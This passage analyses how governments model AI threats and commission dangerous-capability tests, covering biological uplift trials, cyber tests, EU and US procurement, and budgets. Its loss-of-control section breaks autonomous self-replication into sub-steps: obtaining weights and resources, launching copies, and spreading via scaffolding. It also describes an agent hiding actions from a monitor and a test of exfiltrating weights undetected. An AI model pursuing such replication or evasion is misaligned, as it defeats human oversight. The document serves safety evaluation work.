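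Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote the queries. The second group was included to ask questions an unskilled attacker might ask. At least three people worked on each task, and five on the tasks where the specialists expected AI to help most. Together, the two groups produced 2,991 queries. The researchers kept fewer than half of these after removing any that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merging duplicates, and setting aside questions that would apply to any kind of terrorism.

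Because every query belongs to a task, testers can see where a model's strengths lie. They can't tell from total scores which of two models would help an attacker more. In an example from the paper, one model answers 40 questions out of 100 and another answers 50. If the questions fall into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, the first model may have answered four in every group, and the second all the questions in five groups and none in the rest.

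Ackerman and colleagues kept the general questions for other tests, which keeps this one focused. But a government that used this test alone would miss whether a model helps with general matters like secret communication, and that help might be just what an attacker lacks. Ackerman and colleagues themselves criticise earlier tests for neglecting operational matters such as choosing a target.

*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026) criticises the framework as mainly task-centred, lacking both an explicit scale of escalation and a view of the whole life cycle of misuse. The life-cycle criticism is hard to reconcile with the framework's coverage, which runs from the first decision to the attack. The criticism about escalation is fairer, because the framework has no rule for when a set of good answers becomes serious enough to act on, and a government would have to set that threshold itself.

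Ackerman and colleagues also withhold the full task list because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They offer the complete schema only to people with a record of AI safety work. A government could presumably ask for it, but most outside biologists can't check it any better than they can check UK AISI's biological tests.

### From attack scenarios to cyber tests

For cyber risks, the AI Security Institute first works with the NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and other government experts to identify scenarios in which AI could cause significant harm. It then defines the capabilities a model would need in each scenario, and tries to establish how much expertise a person would need to get the model to use them. The skills covered by its automated tests include researching software weaknesses, gathering intelligence on a target, and building malicious tools. The tests rise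 in difficulty to roughly the level of a cybersecurity expert.

In its May 2025 agenda, the institute listed as future work identifying which capabilities were most likely to be bottlenecks. It had already built dozens of automated tests by then, so it had written many of them before settling which step mattered most. That is defensible when a capability is advancing quickly, since a test of a plausible step is better than none, but a large collection of tests is not evidence of a finished threat model. The institute also planned to break down its risk models for criminal misuse into "load bearing activities".

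Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at the institute, show how to connect a threat scenario to a test score. Each of their risk models specifies a threat actor, a method of causing harm and a target. Testers choose proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, and they need evidence from experts or human baselines that skill at the proxy predicts skill at the attack. They also need to choose how to run the test, for example with a fully automatic evaluation or an uplift study.

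To limit the work, Goemans and colleagues begin with the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't help with basic attacks, they reason, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible, but it assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for models. Models perform unevenly across cyber tasks, so one could fail a beginner's task and still do well at a specialised one. The argument also works only for weak models. Now that leading models can complete UK AISI's hardest simulated attacks, their developers would need to base their case on safeguards or on the model's reliability. Governments can still use the same breakdown to decide what to test.

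### Fault trees and graphs for autonomous systems

Analysis of loss of control can't start from a human attacker, so the AI Security Institute borrows methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One is the fault tree, in which analysts start with an accident and work backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is that an AI agent does serious damage inside a company. That could require the agent to attempt something harmful, the monitoring system to miss it, and staff to react too late. The monitoring system might miss it either because the agent hid its actions or because someone had switched the system off. Preventing any one of the three conditions would prevent the accident, but preventing the monitoring failure would require dealing with both of its possible causes.

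The institute also uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis to look for failures of control, even where no part has broken. Analysts map who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. For instance, an operator's shutdown button and alarm might both work, but the alarm might arrive an hour too late.

These methods show which protections matter. The institute then asks which future AI capabilities would defeat them, and divides each of those into sub-capabilities with a directed acyclic graph. This is a diagram in which arrows run from smaller skills to the larger ones that depend on them, and never lead back to where they started. AISI used this kind of breakdown for autonomous replication, in which a model sets up working copies of itself without human help. In words, a simplified version looks like this:

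- **Replicate without human help**, which requires all of the following:
  - obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
  - obtain resources, either money or computing power;
  - start a copy on a new computer;
  - keep that copy running for a long time.

A graph, unlike a list, can show where one skill feeds into several others. For example, opening an online account could help a model both earn money and rent a computer. If a new model learns to open accounts reliably, the graph shows testers which branches to check again.

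The institute's agenda described 50 tasks based on its breakdown, and the published version, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families. One of the institute's tests checks whether a model can copy out a set of weights while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it. The five frontier models in the *RepliBench* paper did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of its components.

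An average over such tasks can hide the bottleneck. UK AISI reported a 60 per cent success rate on self-replication tests. Models might have completed 60 per cent of the tasks on every branch or, if the four branches had equal numbers of tasks, 80 per cent on three branches and none on the fourth. In the second case, a model could not replicate at all, but one further advance might be enough to let it do so.

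### Missed routes and moving bottlenecks

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right route to harm. An AI agent might be able to spread without stealing any weights, for example, by running copies of its scaffolding on new computers while still using the developer's model over the internet. The developer could cut off that access, so the danger is different, but a test of weight theft would miss it. Similarly, a tester may measure how well a model finds software flaws while criminals use it to trick employees into revealing their passwords.

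Goemans and colleagues treat conventional and novel cyberattacks separately. Testers can list the main conventional attacks from past experience, but not the novel ones. The developer therefore has to watch how people use the model and how attacks are changing, commit in advance to revising its safety argument if something new appears, and show that it could respond in time. These measures give much weaker protection for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. Its threat model therefore has to be broader before release.

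The bottleneck can also change. Suppose that an attack has a laboratory step with a 1 per cent chance of success, a step of obtaining materials with a 10 per cent chance, and several other steps at 50 per cent. At first, the laboratory step is the one to test. If new models raise it to 50 per cent, even perfect laboratory advice could then only double the attacker's chances, while help that raised the materials step to 50 per cent would multiply them by five. A government that kept paying for harder laboratory questions would be measuring progress that no longer mattered much. Defences can also change the bottleneck, for example when suppliers check their customers more carefully.

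Regular reviews can catch some of this. Ackerman and colleagues asked their specialists for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years. They also attached each question to a task, so when technology changes, only the affected parts need revision. A testing body could review its threat models on a fixed date, and whenever a model passes the test for the current bottleneck or investigators find a real attack that took a different route. Outside specialists can help. For example, the EU AI Office has hired contractors for risk-modelling workshops.

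Open-ended probing by experts can reveal things that a review on paper would not. At the AI Security Institute, cyber and AI specialists explore together what a model can do, without a fixed list of questions. The teams also look for the least human help an AI agent needs to finish a task. This helps with threat modelling because the points where a person has to step in are likely to be the current bottlenecks. If experts had to intervene at the third and fifth stages of an attack in spring but only at the fifth in autumn, the next test should concentrate on the fifth.

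Experts can also miss things. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on their framework has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, and a real attacker may be more motivated to find an unusual route. They therefore want to combine question sets with red teaming, in which people play the attacker, and they plan to include participants with different levels of skill. Beginners are useful because they might get stuck on a step that an expert would complete without noticing its difficulty, which shows the testers that they should have included it.

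## Who builds the tests and how governments pay for them

Once officials know which capability they want to test, they need someone to write the test. Much of the expertise is in private companies, including those that sell the models, while governments hold the most sensitive information about weapons. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, compare four ways to get the work done:

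- **A public institute builds the test itself.** It can use classified information and is independent of developers, but the work is expensive and no other organisation learns how to do it.
- **The institute builds the test with hired experts.** It gains their knowledge and can still oversee the work, but coordination takes time and money.
- **A government, foundation or company funds a third party to build the test independently.** Third parties can experiment and repeat each other's work, but officials know less about how they made the test.
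- **The developer builds the test.** It has the expertise and the model, and can often do the job cheaply, but it gains from a favourable result.

Third parties are not always independent either. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an organisation that relies on developers for income has a reason to keep them happy.

### The criteria applied to two tests

The paper's main text numbers eight criteria for choosing who should build a test, four about the danger and four about the method, though its abstract refers to nine. The table applies them to two invented tests. One uses secret information to check whether a model, with its safeguards off, can guide someone through making an advanced biological weapon. The other is a public set of programming tasks that a computer can mark.

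| Criterion | Secret pathogen test | Public coding test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the danger | Rare | Common |
| Sensitive information | Classified | None |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Low, because many coding tests exist |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in government, because the public would suffer most of the harm | Less important, because a bad test would do less damage |
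| Access to the model | Deep, including versions without safeguards | The same as any customer's |
| Cost | High | Low |
| Expertise in the method | Specialists in drawing out a model's abilities | Ordinary software engineers |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard for outsiders | Easy, because anyone can run it |

Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can build a test. Among those candidates, they ask who would be fastest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test.

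By these criteria, a government team should build the pathogen test, and the paper's conclusion for a similar example is the same. A university, a contractor or even a developer could build the coding test. A developer might choose tasks that make its models look good, but others could run the same tasks and object to the choice.

The criteria can also conflict. The pathogen test involves classified information, which is a reason to choose a government team, but few of the people who understand both pathogens and AI models work for governments. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for security clearances, since much of the work on biological tests involves no classified information. For example, outside virologists could write questions about failed laboratory procedures, and officials with clearances could add the classified part.

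Urgency can conflict with independence. Suppose a developer could have a test ready in two months and a government team would need eight. The paper recommends the quickest builder when serious harm could come soon, but a larger role for government when companies have the wrong incentives. It doesn't say how to weigh these against each other. Officials could use the developer's test for the first six months while their own team builds another. A warning from the developer's test would be convincing because the developer had no reason to want one, but a reassuring result would be much weaker evidence.

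Since the public cannot check secret tests, a government can pay for an outside review. The UK government's procurement site, Find a Tender, lists a "Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies", with offers between £63,542.92 and £64,000. The higher figure is about 0.1 per cent of the institute's yearly budget and, at an assumed £1,000 a day, would pay one consultant for 64 days. That might be enough time to examine how the institute gets from a threat model to a conclusion, but not to rebuild its tests. A reviewer working for the institute's own department is also less independent than one who reports to Parliament.

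Some of the paper's 15 authors had a stake in the question. Seth Donoughe leads the AI team at SecureBio, which builds biological tests, and others worked for UK AISI and for Apollo Research, a private testing organisation. The paper recommends that governments fund several third parties for uplift studies that use unclassified biological information. This is reasonable because nobody knows which route an attacker would take, but SecureBio was well placed to benefit. A year later, it won a share of the EU's largest known contract for biological tests of AI.

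### The EU's €9 million tender

The EU AI Office chose to hire outside experts. Its tender (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032) was worth €9,080,000 in total and was split into six contracts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four cover the risks that developers must always assess under the Code of Practice: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The fifth covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents in any domain.

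The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes tasks that the five risk lots share, though their scope varies:

- hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds;
- build new test tools that only the Commission can use;
- fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and a reporting template for risk assessments;
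- carry out complex work on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies;
- brief the office regularly on new models, incidents and testing techniques.

This package covers most of the steps from a broad domain to a usable result, but it also gives one contractor a great deal of influence. The contractor helps decide what counts as dangerous, builds the test and reports new dangers, some of which could lead to more paid work on request. The AI Office takes part in the workshops, but it needs enough specialists of its own to challenge what the contractor proposes.

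FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists FAR.AI's partners as SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN threats and Equistamp for building the tests. FAR.AI will also do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

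One organisation appears on two of the five risk lots, which suggests that there are few qualified bidders. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise thought that few people were able to develop such tests in biology. If three governments issue large contracts at the same time, they may compete for the same specialists and pay more for the same amount of work.

About nine months passed between the first news of the tender and the announcement of a selection. Soon after the Code of Practice missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that a tender was coming. The call was open by 17 July, when BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave 25 August as the deadline for bids. FAR.AI announced on 2 February 2026 that it had been selected. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

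The earlier timing example allowed only three months for commissioning a test. If commissioning took six and a half months, the lead time would rise from 21 months to 24 and a half, and at the faster growth rate the project would be nearly six months late instead of two. The EU has reduced this problem for later tests, because the AI Office can now order extra work from its contractors without another full competition.

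The notice's description of the lots gives their subjects but not their values, and neither the newsletter nor the winners' announcements give amounts. The tender therefore doesn't show how the Commission divided its money between dangers, or whether it considers cyberattacks a higher priority than manipulation. An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or about €500,000 a year over three years, the length of the CBRN contract. The real amounts may be quite different because the tasks vary in scope.

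Three years is also a short time for work that needs constant upkeep. New models can make a test too easy almost immediately, as happened with UK AISI's Zero Energy range. The EU's contractors will brief the office on such changes, but the briefings won't supply replacement tests. By early 2029, when the CBRN contract is expected to end, the Commission will need either a new contract or staff who can maintain the tools. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a test's results can require detailed knowledge of how it was built. The Commission should therefore get the scoring notes, discarded questions and human baseline data along with the finished test.

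### Budgets and staff in Britain, the United States and the EU

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, estimates CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. It puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

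| Body | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | Just over 100 technical staff |
| CAISI | $10 million a year from Congress, plus about $5 million a year from the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's |
| EU AI Office | €9.08 million for the six lots, on top of the office's own budget | More than 125, including lawyers and administrators |

Congress's official statement on the 2026 budget supports the $10 million figure but makes it a ceiling. Federal Budget IQ's *fy26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the statement as providing "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, also gives $10 million and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget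 of $80 million to $90 million, which matches £66 million at an exchange rate between about $1.21 and $1.36 to the pound.

The comparison understates total American spending. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports at least $55 million for NIST's wider work on measuring AI, though much of that may be unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Other agencies also pay for tests. For instance, a June 2026 executive order gave a classified cyber benchmark to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

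Even so, $10 million would employ only 40 testers if each cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, and would leave nothing for computing or contracts. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI's larger budget helps it find more vulnerabilities, although CAISI may report some findings only to other officials.

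More funding won't immediately solve the shortage of testing experts. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that these experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Such postings bring in current knowledge, but someone else has to maintain the tests after each expert leaves. Europe has a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who said most member states were "almost broke" and losing technical experts to better-paid jobs.

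### The American bills

No law establishes CAISI, so an administration could close it. The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a bill from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, would give it a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), unanimously according to FedScoop. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in its yearly budget.

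Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. His earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included that figure for the 2027 to 2029 budget years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Accounts differ on why the committee's bill left it out. FedScoop says Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. Transformer's sources blamed a procedural rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

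The bill then stalled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no bill in the package had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. CAISI has support in both parties, so a new version may do well, but a testing body cannot hire people on that expectation.

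A rival proposal, the American AI Security Act, would give the work to the NSA. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill, which two congressmen introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the NSA examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. But the bill would let a company release its model if the government missed the deadline, so a model could be released without review if the government lacked enough staff or ready-made tests.

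More funding would not guarantee that CAISI's findings reach the public. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. ABC News reports that it has no permanent director and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* said coordination problems had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. Supporters of the move expect it to bring more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that politicians will alter or suppress unwelcome results.

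### SecureBio and the case for paying twice

A contract works well when a government can describe what it wants and check what it gets. SecureBio (2026) calls its EU work its second major government contract for biological tests, after an award from CAISI, but doesn't give the amount of either. For the EU, it will supply existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones to fill gaps, and measure how human experts perform on the tests.

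Reusing a finished test saves money and lets the AI Office start testing almost immediately, but Washington and Brussels may then depend on the same people's judgment about which virology skills are dangerous. Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 30 per cent of the time. If two governments use that test in the same way, both will miss the capability 30 per cent of the time. If they use different tests with the same miss rate and independent errors, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time. Some duplication between countries is therefore worth paying for, especially in domains where a missed danger could be catastrophic. The drawback is more false alarms. If each test gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, at least one of the two will do so 19 per cent of the time.

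Duplicating the supporting work is harder to justify. Countries do not each need to build their own software for running tests or recruit their own 50 virologists for a human baseline. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could specialise, and that those in countries with leading developers could take on the tests that require deep access to models. That only works if the institutes share results, and the brief interruption in UK AISI's access to American models in 2026 shows why a government might hesitate to depend on another government's results.

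### DualChem and the question of who paid

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the American institute in February 2025. It published the first result, DualChem, on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could produce either a medicine or a poison. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training.

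Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 per cent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more cautious when the risk was high and the benefit low. This points to a weakness in the safeguards, but it would take an uplift study to show how much a novice would gain.

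When Scale asked where to begin, the government chose chemistry. A public body therefore set the priority, and a company did much of the building. FedScoop does not report who paid. Under US law, an agency can contribute staff, equipment and premises to this type of agreement but cannot pay its partner, so Scale presumably covered its own costs. That makes the arrangement attractive for a centre with $10 million a year.

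The drawback is that the partner has its own reasons for taking part. Scale builds tests for private clients as well as public ones, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other domains. There is no sign that these interests affected DualChem. But a government relying on such a test should know who else pays the supplier, keep the supplier's other clients away from the questions, and have an independent reviewer check a sample of the scoring. The company may also stop maintaining a donated test if its priorities change.

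DualChem appeared 20 months after the agreement, whereas UK AISI took five months to build its Zero Energy range. The two projects are too different for a fair comparison of speed, and the agreement may have begun long before work on the questions did. Still, free help is a poor choice for an urgent test unless the government has a contract that requires the partner to finish by a certain date.

### Grants, prizes and long-term research centres

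Grants are useful when nobody yet knows what a good test looks like. A government can fund five universities to try five methods and later pay for a full version of the best one. However, it gives up some control and may get a publishable paper instead of a test that officials can run every month.

Researchers also need access to models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) says that people who investigate models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. It also describes outside testing as fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want public bodies to negotiate access on behalf of third parties. A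 body that did this could also hold the contract and pay the tester, so the tester's income would not depend on pleasing the developer.

With a prize, the government pays only for success. This suits a public coding test, because judges can run each entry to see whether it separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose the prize is £500,000 and an entry costs £150,000 to prepare. If three equally good teams compete, each wins about £167,000 on average, slightly more than it spends. With five, the average falls to £100,000, so teams will stay away unless they have another reason to enter. A prize would also be a very bad way to get a pathogen test, because it would encourage strangers to write down dangerous methods, and most of them would receive neither money nor supervision.

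The United States can also use federally funded research and development centres, which suit tests that need years of upkeep. A university, non-profit or company runs each centre for a government agency under a renewable agreement of up to five years. The centre can have access to sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors cannot see, and it must avoid conflicts of interest. NIST has sponsored one for cybersecurity since 2014, run by the non-profit MITRE.

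Such a centre could keep experienced staff, secret test questions and human baseline data together as governments and contractors change. It could also pay more than the civil service. But a centre is slow to create and faces little competition once established. CAISI could hardly afford a new centre on its present budget, but it could add a small testing team to an existing one and keep enough of its own experts to judge the team's work.

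## Building a valid test before any incident

A test that a contractor delivers on time and on budget may still measure the wrong thing. In most fields, people check for this by comparing scores with later outcomes. Without an AI-assisted pandemic to compare against, nobody can directly check whether a high score predicts harm.

Waiting may not help either. Suppose a model gets a high score, the government imposes strict safeguards, and no attack follows. The safeguards may have worked, or the test may have been wrong.

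In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, published guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* distinguishes construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure) from external validity (whether the results hold outside the test). Testers can work on construct validity before any disaster, for example by having virologists confirm that a question requires virology. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to demonstrate external validity, but this is harder, because for a pandemic they can only argue from indirect evidence.

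### Substitutes for a real attack

Testers use four main kinds of indirect evidence, and each leaves something out.

| Method | What testers observe | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model gives the right answer | Whether anyone could act on the answer |
| Practical tasks | Whether the model can finish a piece of work using software tools | Hands-on skill, materials and the person using the model |
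| Expert probing | What specialists can get out of the model in open-ended sessions | How often a less skilled user would get the same help |
| Uplift studies | Whether people do better with the model than without it | Steps too dangerous to include, and attackers unlike the volunteers |

Tests made up of knowledge questions cost the least to repeat. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST's draft guidance describes automated tests as best suited to structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers. Automated tests work less well when people are part of what is being measured, as they would be in most biological attacks.

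Practical tasks come closer to real work. On *ABC-Bench*, a set of biological tasks for AI agents, leading models already match or exceed human experts. *ABC-Bench* also tested one task in a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran instructions that made a liquid-handling robot assemble DNA. One success is weak evidence, but it connects a score to a physical result. It also suggests that poor manual lab skills may be less of an obstacle for an attacker with access to an automated laboratory.

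Expert probing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. But it gives no stable basis for judging whether novices in general would benefit, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Judging that requires an uplift study with a comparison group.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such study in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google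 DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task, a warm-up, was measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing adeno-associated virus, which isn't known to cause disease. A fifth task was measuring RNA. Nobody taught the participants how to do any of this. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

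Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions.

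Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI access makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true effect probably lies between making success about a quarter less likely and making it about 2.6 times as likely.

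Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A test that recorded only final success would not have shown this difference.

### What the trial could not settle

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 per cent. A government would want to know about an effect of that size for a danger as severe as a pandemic.

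The result still makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and these users, since a fivefold increase on a typical task is well outside the interval. It is hard to say, however, whether the trial overstates or understates the help a real attacker would get. The organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory and simplified the DNA task, so succeeding in the trial was easier than succeeding alone would be. But 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better than volunteers did after four hours of training.

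The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), recalls that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Four people had spent more than a year setting up and running the trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so a trial like this cannot be a routine check before each release.

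### How models can outscore virologists and barely help novices

The results seem odd compared with those of the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR.

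The experts' average score was about 22 per cent, partly because the marking is strict. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a person must pick out all the correct ones to get the mark. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get a six-statement question right about 26 per cent of the time (0.8⁶). A virologist can therefore score 22 per cent while judging most of the individual statements correctly.

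A second uplift study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), used the same test but was done entirely on computers. Novices scored 5.1 per cent on the test with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with AI, compared with 22.2 per cent for experts. Across eight sets of tasks, the paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose between three- and fourfold, from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. Only ten people took the written tests, so the virology result is less certain than it looks.

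Both results can be true because the tests required different skills. A person using AI to answer a written question needs to describe the problem and choose among the replies. Keeping cells alive for weeks also requires avoiding contamination, noticing when a culture looks unhealthy and keeping going after failures. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands. In the DNA task, the models also often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors.

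Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know how to get good answers from a model. The computer study offers some support for this, since models working alone often did better than novices using them, scoring 49 per cent to the novices' 25 per cent on one molecular biology test. But the same novices beat the experts at virology questions, so poor prompting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies. Physical skill probably explains a good part of it.

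When models did worse than experts on virology tests, governments could find a low score fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot solve a problem on paper is unlikely to guide a novice through it in a laboratory. A high score removes that reassurance without showing that novices can now make a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developer, similarly treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

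### Newer uplift studies

The largest uplift study since then appeared in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues, mostly from Amazon, recruited 527 people with limited training to write attack plans for an imagined attacker in one of the four CBRN domains. One group had only internet search, a second had an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

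The researchers decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological domain met this standard. In biology, experts judged 19 per cent of the assisted plans to contain expert-level instruction, but the plans did not improve enough to meet it. The researchers report that extra training and filters brought the model back below their thresholds when they tested it again.

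A rule with so many conditions produces few false alarms but is more likely to miss a real effect. The company also tested its own model. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades show what experts think would happen. The laboratory trial is a reason to be cautious about those grades, because experts had predicted its results badly.

Studies in physical laboratories remain rare. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a small pilot in which Los Alamos National Laboratory employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. Alongside the trial of 153 novices, it cites work in which current frontier models accurately described how to recover live poliovirus from commercially made DNA.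 Uplift requires accurate guidance, but that finding does not show whether a novice could follow it.

### From a laboratory result to the chance of an outbreak

Even a perfect uplift study does not measure how much more likely a disaster has become, which is what a minister would want to know. One way to estimate this is to ask forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) before the results of the laboratory trial were known.

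The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8 and 16 per cent, though the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they saw the results. If a later trial found 25 per cent laboratory success with AI and 5 per cent without, they would put the risk at about 0.7 per cent, roughly double their initial estimate.

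This is the closest available way to convert a test result into an estimate of real harm, but it consists entirely of opinion. Its main use is to make officials state, before a trial, how much each possible result would change their minds.

### Getting a model to show its full ability

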